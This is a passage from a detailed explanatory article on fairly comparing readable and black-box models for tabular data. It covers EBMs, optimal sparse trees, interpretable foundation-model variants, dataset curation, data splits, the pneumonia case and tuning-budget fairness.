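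The software fits pairs of inputs after the single-input curves. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) proposed adding pairs in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* because GAMs with only single-input curves were significantly less accurate than complex models that allow interactions. A table with 50 columns has 1,225 possible pairs, too many to fit in full, so their algorithm, FAST, roughly tests each pair first. It cuts each input once, which divides the cases into four boxes, and checks how much of the remaining error the four boxes' averages could remove. The software keeps the highest-ranked pairs and boosts a surface for each, again in small steps.

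Since version 0.5.1, released on 8 February 2024, the software no longer rotates strictly through the inputs by default. It gives some steps to the input with the largest expected improvement, and it applies extra smoothing to the curves early in training. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation, these changes can improve accuracy but may also alter the curves. Two studies that both report "an EBM with default settings" may therefore have trained different models.

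InterpretML recommends trying learning rates from 0.0025 to 0.2 and up to 2,000 smoothing rounds, and notes that, contrary to the usual advice, a lower learning rate is not always better. The number of pairs has the most effect on how readable the model is. The default for classification is "3x", meaning three pairs per input, so an EBM for a table with 20 columns could have 60 surfaces as well as its 20 curves. Someone who wants a readable model will usually have to lower this number and check how much accuracy is lost.

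An EBM can't represent interactions among three or more inputs. If young borrowers with large debts are risky only when their interest rates are variable, the model can only approximate this by adding up single-input curves and two-input terms.

### Optimal sparse trees

Decision trees are usually built greedily. The algorithm picks the question that best separates the outcomes at that step, splits the data, and repeats this within each part. It never goes back to change an earlier question.

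An invented example shows how this can fail. A bank has 400 loans, 100 for each combination of two yes-or-no columns: whether the borrower is self-employed and whether the loan is long. A borrower defaults if exactly one of the two is true. Splitting on either column alone doesn't help, because half the loans on each side default. A third column, whether a broker arranged the loan, is only weakly related to default, with 110 of the 200 brokered loans defaulting and 90 of the other 200. The greedy algorithm will split on the broker column first, because only that split improves its predictions immediately. But a tree that splits on self-employment and then on loan length classifies every loan correctly with only four leaves.

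Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees, or GOSDT, looks for the best whole tree. It minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the price of a leaf. With λ = 0.01, the perfect tree costs 0 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, while the single broker question costs 0.45 + 0.02 = 0.47.

The number of possible trees is enormous, so GOSDT uses the same idea as RiskSLIM and discards groups of trees that can't be optimal. Once it has found the tree with an objective value of 0.04, it can ignore every tree with more than four leaves, because the leaf penalty alone would exceed that value. If a half-built tree has a finished leaf with 20 misclassified loans, those mistakes already add 20/400 = 0.05, so the algorithm can discard every way of completing the tree. A leaf with four mistakes or fewer isn't worth splitting, since the extra leaf would add at least as much to the objective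 as the split could remove. No tree can correctly classify all the loans that have identical columns but different outcomes, so these loans set a minimum error that also helps rule out trees. The algorithm also stores its results for each subset of loans, so it doesn't solve the same problem twice when different questions lead to the same subset.

GOSDT produces a small decision tree that can be read as an ordinary flow chart. Billa and colleagues included it in their comparison because its trees are smaller than those from greedy splitting and perform competitively. They also found that methods that explicitly optimise for sparsity take much longer to train.

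The guarantee covers only the training data and trees built from the questions supplied. GOSDT needs yes-or-no columns, so the user has to turn a numeric column such as income into questions such as "below $30,000?". Too few thresholds may leave out the useful one, while too many make the search slow. Later versions can use a boosted-tree model to select thresholds that are likely to be useful, but the result is then optimal only among trees that use those thresholds. Besides the thresholds, the main settings are λ, the maximum depth and the time limit. For a greedy tree, the main settings are the depth and the smallest number of cases allowed in a leaf.

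Even the best tree is bad at capturing gradual trends. If risk rises steadily with debt, a tree with four leaves can still predict at most four different risks. A tree also handles many small, separate effects poorly, and could need 78,125 leaves to reproduce those of the seven-curve GAM.

### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches for a formula without fixing its form in advance. Billa and colleagues used a program called PySR, which keeps a population of formulas, changes them at random, swaps parts between them, and favours those that fit well for their length. The result is one equation, such as debt / income + 0.3 × √(missed payments), which the user can usually choose from a list that runs from short, crude formulas to longer, more accurate ones.

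The main settings are the allowed operations (whether to include logarithms, for example), the formula's maximum length and the running time. If an operation is missing, the formula can only approximate it. The search is partly random, so two runs can give different equations, and there is no proof that either is the best. Billa and colleagues used only one such program because the method needs so much computing, and they used it to predict only quantities, not classes.

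### Networks with a readable last step

Some recent methods keep a neural network but force its last step into a form that people can read. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) does this with an ordinary network. Two others use tabular foundation models, which are networks that are trained in advance on many tables and then predict on a new table by reading its training rows as input, without further training. KernelICL, from *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026), turns the last step into a vote among past cases. TICL³, from *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026), gives every new case its own linear formula.

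| Method | Score | Its black-box counterpart | Readable part | Opaque part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNNTab | 0.809 | 0.806 (same kind of network, unconstrained) | A weighted sum of features | How the network computes the features |
| KernelICL | 82.9% | 83.05% (TabICL) | How much each past case counts | Why two cases count as similar |
| TICL³ | 83.4% | 84.5% (TabICLv2) | The formula for the case at hand | How the network's output led to that formula |

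The scores for XNNTab are macro F1 averaged over seven datasets. Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and gives every class equal weight. The scores for KernelICL and TICL³ are accuracies, averaged over 55 datasets for KernelICL and 386 evaluations for TICL³. Because the data differ, each method should be compared only with its own counterpart.

**XNNTab.** Elhadri and colleagues first train an ordinary neural network. For census data on income, its last hidden layer has 32 units, and each usually responds to a mixture of things. They then train a second small network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the values of these units from 64 new features, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any one person. They hope each feature will stand for one thing. Next, they retrain the output layer on the rebuilt values while keeping everything else fixed. Finally, they multiply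 the two layers of weights that follow the features, so that each class score is a weighted sum of the 64 features.

The features still have no names, so Elhadri and colleagues take the people who strongly activate a feature and search for a short rule that fits only them. One rule, "female, 18 or younger, working less than 25 hours a week", covers 236 of the 978 people who strongly activate its feature, and a reader doesn't learn what the other 742 have in common. Some features get no rule, although the model still uses them. The rules are therefore post-hoc explanations of an opaque layer, as Elhadri and colleagues partly acknowledge. The sums can also be long. On data about forest types, an average of 115 features are active in each prediction, compared with three on spam.

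XNNTab does show that the autoencoder barely lowers its network's score. But gradient-boosted trees averaged 0.827 on the same seven datasets and were six points ahead on the forest data. The claim that XNNTab outperforms interpretable models is weaker, because the only interpretable competitors were a logistic regression and a greedy tree, with no EBM. Elhadri and colleagues tuned only the number of training iterations for the logistic regression. It scored 0.358 on a car dataset where the tree scored 0.932, perhaps partly because ranked categories were entered as single numbers instead of separate columns. The trees could be up to 20 questions deep, which allows more than a million leaves.

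**KernelICL.** The foundation model TabICL turns each row of a table into a list of 512 numbers, and normally a further network turns this list into a prediction. Miftachov and colleagues replace that last network with a weighted average of known outcomes:

p = Σ wᵢyᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if past borrower i defaulted and 0 if not. The weights add up to 1 and are larger for borrowers whose 512 numbers are closer to those of the new applicant. If three past borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two defaulted, the predicted risk is 80%. Miftachov and colleagues then retrained the network on artificial tables so that this vote works well. The vote reached 82.87% accuracy, and a version with an ordinary last network and the same retraining reached 82.91%, so the voting rule itself reduced accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. TabICL in its usual form, which averages 32 runs, reached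 83.33%.

The vote usually involves many rows. With 1,000 past borrowers, it would typically be about as spread out as an equal vote among 286 of them, which is too many files for a loan officer to read. Limiting the vote to the five nearest cases makes it easy to check but lowers accuracy to 81.3%. The accuracy lost for readability is therefore closer to two points, which is more than the headline figure.

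A person can look up the five cases but can't see why the network treats them as similar, though indirect checks are possible. On a diabetes dataset, Miftachov and colleagues found that the chosen neighbours resembled the patient most closely in blood glucose and body mass index, the main known risk factors. With five neighbours, KernelICL was right for 75.3% of 154 test patients, compared with 68.8% when they measured similarity on the raw columns.

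**TICL³** uses a newer version of the same foundation model, TabICLv2. The network first produces a prediction and a list of numbers for each training row, without seeing that row's own outcome. TICL³ then fits one linear formula to the network's predictions, rather than the true outcomes, across the whole table. For each new case, it finds the 400 training rows that the network represents most similarly and fits a second linear formula to the first formula's errors on those rows. The prediction is the sum of the two formulas, corrected to keep probabilities between 0 and 1.

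Unlike SHAP values, the coefficients a person reads are the ones that produce the score. But Eisenberg and colleagues point out that the coefficients don't show how a column affected the choice of similar rows or the fitting of the coefficients. A column with a coefficient of zero can still change the prediction by changing which rows the formula is based on. The formula also changes from case to case, so there is no single model to inspect before use. Only the shared formula, before the local correction, stays the same. Its accuracy on ten datasets was 76.1%, compared with 89.9% after the correction.

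Eisenberg and colleagues also tested the coefficients on artificial data, where they knew which columns determined the outcome. TICL³ identified these columns better than an EBM did in all four tests. LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a simple model around one prediction, did better still when they applied it to the original black box. They don't treat LIME as a direct competitor, because its scores don't produce predictions. But the result shows that a formula can accurately describe how a model calculates its predictions and still be a mediocre guide to which columns determine the outcome.

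Eisenberg and colleagues also used at most 1,600 training rows from each dataset. TICL³ beat CatBoost, a popular form of gradient-boosted trees, in 266 of the 386 evaluations, but this is weak evidence that it would do so for a bank with a million past loans.

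## Choosing data that represent the application

The choice of datasets can determine which model performs best in a comparison. Researchers usually take datasets from public collections, but many of these are copies of one another, outputs of a formula, or images converted to rows of numbers. A bank learns little from a comparison on such data. Even with suitable data, the best model can change depending on how researchers split the rows into training and test sets, or which columns they prepare.

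### How TabArena chose its datasets

*TabArena* began with 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks. Two of its researchers examined them by hand, and only 51 passed.

TabArena required each dataset to be unique within the benchmark and intended, by its creators or later users, for a real prediction task. The data had to record real events and be tabular in origin. Each dataset needed between 500 and 250,000 training rows, and a random split had to suit the task. TabArena also rejected datasets if earlier processing had irreversibly leaked the answers into the columns. The remaining conditions covered licences, automatic downloading and ethics.

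| First reason for rejection | Datasets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate or variant | 491 | 118 tables generated from physics equations |
| Not tabular in origin | 135 | Images of handwritten digits |
| Not a real prediction task | 123 | Surveys that nobody meant to use for prediction |
| Too small, poor quality or restrictive licence | 183 | 142 tables with too few rows |
| Random split unsuitable | 68 | Records that need a split by date |

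The published counts leave two datasets unexplained. The researchers stopped checking each dataset at the first problem they noticed, so the later rows of the table undercount the problems they list. They counted leaks as quality problems and gave no separate total, but quality and licensing together account for only 41 rejections.

This makes earlier results look weaker. TabArena's standard was met by 13 of the 196 datasets in a 2023 comparison of neural networks and boosted trees. Benchmarks had also used the same dataset name for different data, with columns removed or even a different outcome to predict, so their scores were often not comparable.

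TabArena's rules are not ideal for testing readable models, though. Medical datasets tend to be small, so the 500-row minimum removes many cases where a simple model might do well. The rules also allow anonymised columns, which make even a GAM unreadable.

### Random, time-based and grouped splits

Whether a random split is suitable depends on what the model is for. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two analysts with the same card transactions. Alice wants to find fraud among past transactions, so she can hold out a random sample for testing. Bob wants to block fraud as it happens, so he has to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. A random split would overestimate how well Bob's model works, and a time-based split would underestimate how well Alice's does.

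The bank is in Bob's position. Suppose a factory closes in March, and many of its workers default on loans they took out that spring. A random split puts some of these loans in the training set and others in the test set. A flexible model can learn that loans from that town in those months are risky, which raises its test score but doesn't help it assess next year's applicants. If the bank trains on loans up to December and tests on the following year's, learning this pattern doesn't raise the score. A short scorecard can include few such details, so a random split probably favours the black box.

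When data have several rows per person, hospital or machine, a grouped split keeps all the rows from each one together, in either the training set or the test set. For example, one dataset for detecting Parkinson's disease has 195 voice recordings, with several from each person. After a random split, a model can score well by recognising voices from the training set, which wouldn't work for a new patient with no earlier recordings.

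*Beyond IID* tested what happens when researchers split grouped data at random instead of keeping each group together. On a dataset about which molecules smell of musk, almost every model made no errors after a random split. On another, about how long programs take to solve logic problems, the random split made the task much easier and changed the ranking of the models. Kendall's tau between the rankings under the two splits was only 0.49, which means that about a quarter of all pairs of models swapped places. The researchers chose these two datasets as examples, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

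Many older datasets can't be split by time because they lack timestamps. In existing benchmarks, *TabReD* (2024) found 53 datasets that may drift because they were collected over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed.

### BeyondArena

*Beyond IID* introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark that covers all three kinds of split. Its curators collected 1,128 datasets from 21 earlier benchmark studies, public repositories and competition websites, and kept 142. Of these, 103 use random splits, 21 time-based splits and 18 grouped splits. The curators tried to automate the selection with AI agents, but the agents made up missing details about the data, so people made the final decisions. About half of the chosen datasets were reviewed by at least two curators.

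For each time-based task, the curators worked out how far ahead the application needs to predict. They cut the data at several dates, each with at least half of the data before it, then trained on everything before the cut and tested on what followed. One of these tasks uses just over a million loans from Lending Club, an American lending company, and is much closer to the bank's problem than a random split of a few thousand rows. At the other extreme, a hepatitis dataset has 155 patients.

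BeyondArena's mix of datasets makes some results hard to interpret. Of the time-based datasets, 57% have over 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. If a model does badly on the time-based datasets, the cause may be their size and not the passage of time. BeyondArena also doesn't settle the dispute about readable models, because the only readable model it tests is a linear one. A team could use its data and splits to test EBMs and scorecards, after removing the datasets with anonymised columns.

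### Who prepares the columns

Feature engineering means making new columns out of existing ones. Suppose the bank has each applicant's month-end account balance for each of the last twelve months, and the number of overdrawn months is what matters. A five-line scorecard can use at most five of the twelve balances, but if an analyst adds a column with the count, one line is enough. A network can learn to count overdrawn months from the raw balances, given enough examples.

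In a hypothetical example, the new column might raise the scorecard's AUC from 0.72 to 0.78 and the network's from 0.79 to 0.80. The gap is 0.07 on the raw columns and 0.02 on the prepared ones. If only the scorecard gets the new column, the gap is 0.01. Readers who see only one of these gaps can't tell how much it depends on the choice of columns, which can affect AUC more than the choice of model.

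Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues measured this effect in *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data* (2024), using ten datasets from Kaggle, a website where companies offer prizes for the best predictions. They rebuilt the columns that successful competitors had made and trained seven models with and without them. Adding these columns changed the models' ranking considerably and shrank the gaps between them. The neural networks improved too, so they had not been finding all the patterns captured by these columns on their own.

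CatBoost led on the raw columns but lost its advantage after manual feature engineering. On one insurance dataset, it ranked at the very top of the competition without it. XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, beat only 40% of the competitors at first, but 99% after the researchers replaced each category with a number based on its average outcome. CatBoost makes similar replacements automatically, so part of its lead came from built-in feature engineering.

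These figures exaggerate the differences, because competitors' scores are often so close that a tiny improvement moves a model up many places. Tschalzev and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, and all seven models were black boxes, so their study doesn't show that readable models catch up when they get better columns. It does give a reason to expect some catching up, because the experts mostly combined columns rather than transforming single ones, and a GAM with only single-input curves can't produce such combinations itself.

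There is little newer evidence. *Beyond IID* examined one narrow choice, whether to delete the column that identifies the group, such as a hospital number. On datasets where each row has its own outcome, the rankings with and without that column agreed even less (a Kendall's tau of 0.43) than they did in the test of random splits. TabArena adds no engineered columns and acknowledges that adding them could change its ranking.

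A fair comparison should give both models the same prepared columns, report their scores on the raw columns as well, and record how many hours the experts spent on the preparation. If the black box reaches the same score on raw data, those hours are part of the extra work that a readable model requires. The new columns also have to be readable. In one competition, the experts turned nine columns into 315, which would defeat the purpose of a short scorecard.

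### The pneumonia case

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Doctors could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, and on one dataset they beat logistic regression by about 0.02 in AUC. A less accurate method, which produced readable if-then rules, learned that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die.

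The pattern in the records was real. Caruana (2017) explains that doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner, and as a result of both, they survived more often than other patients. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and using the network to decide on admissions could have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive. The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, but they didn't know what other harmful patterns it contained, so they judged it too risky and chose logistic regression.

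An ordinary test would have missed the problem. To use invented numbers, suppose 10% of patients without asthma die, while 20% of asthmatics would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care. Because the hospitals give asthmatics intensive care, their records show 5% of asthmatics dying, the model predicts 5%, and test patients from the same hospitals confirm it. Splitting the data by time wouldn't reveal the problem, and neither would data from another hospital if doctors there also send asthmatics to intensive care. Running the model silently alongside the doctors would miss it for the same reason.

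If testing is what counts, as LeCun holds, the model would need a different test, in which its advice determines who is admitted. A randomised trial of that kind would probably have exposed the problem, but it would have denied asthmatics care they needed. Caruana says that collecting the correct data would be unethical. Using records of the care each patient received would have been safer. Researchers could then have compared patients who had the same treatment, as long as enough asthmatics had received ordinary care.

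A doctor who suspects a problem with asthma can easily test a network without being able to read it. She gives it the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and compares the predictions. But this only works for problems she already suspects. Caruana reports in his AAAS abstract that a modern GAM showed similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which the rule-based method had missed. He believes the old network had learned these too, but nobody knew to look for them at the time.

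This is the best argument for reading a model as well as testing it, but it has limits. Caruana infers what the network had learned and doesn't report checking it. Reading the GAM reveals only the pattern, and seeing that the pattern is dangerous takes medical knowledge. Whether it is dangerous also depends on how the model is used. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the unrepaired model good for a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually receive.

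Lenders have a similar problem. A bank knows whether the applicants it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the ones it refused would have. If its staff approved self-employed people only after extra checks, self-employment may look safer in the records than it is.

### Accepting or rejecting a dataset

The team should make these checks before it sees any scores, so that nobody can drop a dataset because the wrong model won.

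1. Trace the dataset to its original source. Reject it if it is a copy of one already chosen, the output of a formula, or a set of images turned into columns.
2. Write down who will use the prediction and when. Remove every column that wouldn't be known at that moment, and reject the dataset if the leak can't be undone.
3. Choose the split that matches this use. If it requires dates or group identifiers that the dataset lacks, reject the dataset.
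4. Ask a future user to explain what the columns mean. If they can't, the dataset is no use for comparing readable models.
5. Ask whether earlier decisions, such as sending asthmatics to intensive care, affected the recorded outcomes. If the model would change those decisions, accept the dataset only if the records allow a correction. Otherwise, a high score is not evidence that the model is safe to use.
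6. Prepare the columns once, for all the models, and keep the raw version.

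## Giving both sides the same tuning effort

Suppose the bank's analysts give every model the same table of loans. They run a scorecard once with the software's default settings, then spend a month improving a neural network. The network's AUC is 0.03 higher. Some of that lead may come from the network and some from the month of work, but the analysts can't tell from the two final scores how much each contributed.

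### Three kinds of effort

The most visible effort is the tuning done in the study itself, which includes the number of settings the analysts try for each model and the computing time they use. They control both, so they can give every model the same amount of each.

Tuning effort also includes work that other people did earlier, since a popular program's default settings may reflect years of trial and error. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning*, Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write alternative components for five black-box models, then tuned each model on 45 datasets with and without the additions. Four of the five improved. The exception was RealMLP, a neural network whose designers had already tuned its defaults across many datasets. The additions left its results on numerical outcomes about the same and made it 0.8% worse at classification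 on medium and large datasets. A single run of RealMLP with default settings therefore benefits from a lot of earlier tuning, and counting it as one trial understates the effort behind it.

Some inherited effort lies in practitioners' knowledge rather than in the software. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, mention centring the data first, shuffling training rows, stopping training early and choosing the right starting values. People who know a method well may find these steps too trivial to write down, but a newcomer who leaves them out will get poor results.

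The last kind of effort went into hardware. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives deep learning as an example, because it took off once researchers ran it on graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once. Searching for an optimal scorecard or tree probably gains much less from such chips, because the search rules out groups of candidates one after another.

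A team can't give scorecards a decade of chip design, or give ART networks the attention that deep networks have had. It can only disclose the difference by naming the machine, the software version and the state of each program. It can, however, ask each method's designers for their undocumented tricks. The comparison will then show which method works better with today's tools. That is what a bank needs to know, but it doesn't show which method would be better if both had received the same investment.

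### How much a search adds

Suppose that each setting of a model gives an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90, and that all values in this range are equally likely. The chance that one trial scores no more than v is (v − 0.80)/0.10. The chance that n independent trials all score no more than v is that number to the power n. Averaging over v gives

expected best of n trials = 0.80 + 0.10 × n/(n + 1)

The formula makes sense because n scores scattered along the range divide it into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, and the best score is one gap below the top.

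| Trials | Expected best AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 |
| 4 | 0.880 |
| 9 | 0.890 |
| 24 | 0.896 |
| 99 | 0.899 |

If two teams use the same family of models, and one runs a single trial while the other runs 99, the second team will score about 0.049 higher on average. Running nine trials instead of one would close 0.040 of that gap, so even a modest search removes much of the unfairness. Good settings may be rarer in practice, especially for models with many hyperparameters, and the same gains would then take more trials.

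The tuned model's 0.05 advantage can be real or due to luck. If some settings are better than others, the tuned model will also do better on next year's applicants, although the untuned one could have done just as well with the same tuning. If all the settings are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best of 99 will score 0.899 on the validation set but about 0.850 on the test set.

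Real scores are rarely spread evenly. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula that works with whatever scores a search has produced, as long as the settings were drawn at random:

expected best of n trials = Σ v × (F(v)ⁿ − F⁻(v)ⁿ)

The sum runs over the distinct scores v. F(v) is the share of trials that scored v or less, and F⁻(v) is the share that scored strictly less. The bracketed term is the chance that v is the best score in n trials. The analysts already have these scores, so drawing the curve takes no further training.

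In an invented example, four trials of a scorecard give AUCs of 0.77, 0.78, 0.78 and 0.79, and four trials of a network give 0.70, 0.74, 0.78 and 0.82. With a budget of two trials, the chance that the network's best score is 0.82 is 1 − (3/4)², or 7/16. The full results are:

| Trials | Scorecard | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.780 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 0.784 | 0.785 |
| 3 | 0.786 | 0.798 |
| 4 | 0.787 | 0.805 |

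The scorecard leads after one trial, the two are about level after two, and the network leads from then on. Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained two models to grade the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale. Logistic regression had better expected performance with fewer than about ten trials, but with more trials it fell behind a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short stretches of text. In another experiment, they compared three ways of representing words for a network. One did best with less than two hours of computing, another with between about six hours and a day, and the third with around ten days. A claim that one model beats another is therefore incomplete unless it states the tuning budget.

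The formula slightly underestimates the best score. The network's best of four was 0.82, but the table gives 0.805, because the formula is based on drawing four trials from the list with repeats allowed, which can miss the best one. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula is biased and derived an unbiased version. However, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. A team can use either version for a comparison if it uses the same one for both sides and runs many more trials than the budgets it wants to discuss.

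### Older methods that caught up

The effect of unequal tuning is large enough to have misled whole research fields. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retuned the LSTM, a neural network design from 1997, and two newer designs that had apparently overtaken it. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The table shows test results on a standard collection of text for networks with about 24 to 28 million adjustable numbers.

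| Design | Earlier published result | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last to first. Melis and colleagues estimate that differences above 1.0 are reliable, and they think the highway network gained less because its inventors had already tuned it more. Some of the improvement came from changes to the networks' input and output layers rather than from tuning. The search also took a lot of computation, with about 1,500 trials for one LSTM, but reusing old settings to avoid a search made the model much less accurate. On a second collection of text, a smaller LSTM had a perplexity of 83.2 with settings borrowed from the first collection and 69.1 with settings chosen for the second.

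Rendle and colleagues found a similar problem with recommender systems, on a benchmark of ten million film ratings. Matrix factorisation, an older method, gives each user and film a list of numbers and predicts a rating by combining the two lists. When the inventors of newer methods ran one version of it for comparison, its typical error was 0.8197 stars. Rendle and colleagues set it up carefully and got 0.7633, slightly better than the best published result for a new method (0.7634). With additions known for about a decade, the error fell to 0.7485.

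Many of the earlier papers had reported small standard deviations and statistically significant differences. These figures describe how much a score varies when the same set-up is run again, so they don't show whether the set-up is good. Rendle and colleagues suggest that incentives partly explain the bad set-ups. The Netflix Prize, a film-rating prediction contest that ended in 2009, rewarded low error regardless of the method. Entrants kept improving plain matrix factorisation, lowering its error from about 0.93 to 0.90, though on slightly different test sets. But researchers who improve an old method usually can't publish the result. Rendle and colleagues also concede that the newer methods might improve with better tuning.

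*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) compares neural recommenders with simple methods that are closer to what a person could follow, such as recommending items that similar users liked. The researchers could reproduce only seven of 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences. They tried 35 settings for each simple method, and simple methods often beat six of those seven. On a dataset of scientific articles, one neural method put the right article in its top five 80.7% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a simple graph method. On product reviews, the same neural method scored 42.0%, while recommending the most popular items to everybody scored 54.3%.

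This comparison was also unbalanced, because Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues used the settings that the neural methods' inventors had reported instead of searching again. Simple methods also don't always win. A longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), describes another neural method that lost to a simple one on three of four datasets, but it also describes an experiment on film ratings where machine-learning methods were clearly better than simple techniques.

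Poorly tuned baselines have also skewed comparisons in image recognition. In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) tested eight methods designed for learning from few images. A standard network tuned over 100 to 250 trials beat seven of them. On one dataset, tuning raised the network's accuracy from about 46% with typical default settings to about 58%.

Careful tuning doesn't always remove a new method's advantage. Inventors of new optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, had claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the usual one, AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) tuned ten optimizers thoroughly and found a speedup of only 1.1 times for the largest models they tested. But in a sequel, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a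 newer variant kept a speedup of 20 to 30%.

These studies show that unequal tuning effort can produce gaps far larger than the 0.01 or 0.02 in AUC that people often argue about with tabular data. Most of the methods in them are black boxes, so the studies don't show that readable models would catch up with deep networks. Researchers who propose readable models are also tempted to tune their own model more than its rivals. The XNNTab paper, for example, compares its model with a barely tuned logistic regression.

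### Budgets that are equal only on paper

In *Winning by Peeking* (August 2026), Zhang and Zhao audited their own software, Orcetra, which chooses and tunes models automatically. They had given Orcetra and two established systems, AutoGluon and FLAML, 60 seconds on each of 513 datasets. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of them, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%. If Orcetra and FLAML were equally good, the chance of such a lopsided result between them would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵.

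Orcetra had two unfair advantages. It checked the time limit only between models, so it used a median of 120 seconds, compared with 62 for AutoGluon and 70 for FLAML. It also scored every candidate on the test set and reported the best score. Zhang and Zhao then repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets with an externally enforced time limit, an equal share of the machine for each system, and model selection on validation data. Orcetra's share of wins on these datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and it was no longer significantly better than AutoGluon or FLAML.

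To separate the two faults, they scored the same searches on 104 datasets with and without choosing on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised Orcetra's win rate from 32.7% to 37.5%. They attribute most of the remaining drop to computing time, which is plausible because FLAML's share of wins rose from 11.2% to 28.0% when it got a fair share of that time. But the second run changed several things at once, so this explanation is less certain.

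Peeking raised accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points on average. The gain was zero on two-thirds of the classification datasets, though it reached 3.25 points on one. Peeking affected the win rate more because many comparisons were close, and the win rate counts every win equally, whatever the margin. Orcetra's median lead over its better rival had been only 0.10 points.

A rule of thumb gives an upper limit for this kind of luck. If K models are equally good, the best of them will appear better than it is by up to about

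σ × √(2 ln K)

where σ is the standard error of one model's score. With 6,000 test rows and 75% accuracy, σ is 0.56 points. With 40 candidates the root is 2.72, so the limit is about 1.5 points. Zhang and Zhao calculated a limit of 1.30 points across their datasets, about five times the bias they measured. The limit is too high mainly because all the candidates face the same test rows. A batch of hard rows lowers every score and doesn't help any candidate to win. The rule is still a useful warning, since a lead smaller than the limit could be luck.

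Interpretable models can also be tuned on the test set, though less obviously. Rudin favors them partly because analysts can read a model, repair the data and fit it again. If the analysts look at the test score after each repair, they are using the test set to choose a model, even without an automated search.

A validation set prevents peeking but not every kind of over-searching. During a search, the leader is the setting with the best validation score so far. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define overtuning as the amount by which the final leader's true error exceeds that of the best earlier leader. They then divide this by the most that the search had gained over the first setting:

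relative overtuning = (final leader's error − lowest error of any leader) / (first setting's error − lowest error of any leader)

Suppose the default setting has a true error of 20%. The search finds a setting with a true error of 16%, then replaces it with one that looks better on the validation set but has a true error of 17%. Relative overtuning is 1/4, because the search lost one of the four percentage points it had gained. If the final setting's true error were 21%, relative overtuning would be 5/4, and the bank would have done better to keep the default.

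Schneider and colleagues estimated these errors on separate test data for seven published collections of tuning runs. They left out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had gained less than 0.001, since the ratio means little there. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, and in about 10% the ratio was above 1. Overtuning is worst with small datasets, so a hospital with records of 300 patients may harm both of its models by running a thousand tuning trials.

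The winning setting's validation score is also partly luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* by searching for good prompts, the instructions given to a language model, for 11 models answering exam questions in mathematics and law. On average, the best prompt's score on the questions used to select it was 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above their reference value.

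Those figures exaggerate the curse because their reference value is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, not the best prompt's true score. The weights favor better prompts only slightly. Two prompts that score 30% and 40% would get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%, so part of the gap reflects the best prompt's real superiority. For a cleaner measure in the same experiments, the researchers chose a prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, which lowered the average scores by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Even a drop of about this size can change whether a prompt search seems to have helped. One model scored 25.5% with its default prompt and appeared to score 25.7% with the best prompt from a search, but choosing and scoring on separate questions gave 24.5%.

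### A protocol for equal effort

A team can measure a tuning budget in trials or in time. Giving every model the same number of trials favours slow models, which get more computing per trial, while giving every model the same amount of time favours fast models, which can try more settings. The simplest solution is to report results under both budgets, next to the results with default settings. The test AUCs below are invented.

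| Model | Default settings | 50 trials | Two hours | Trials finished in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 0.766 | 0.781 | 0.782 | 240 |
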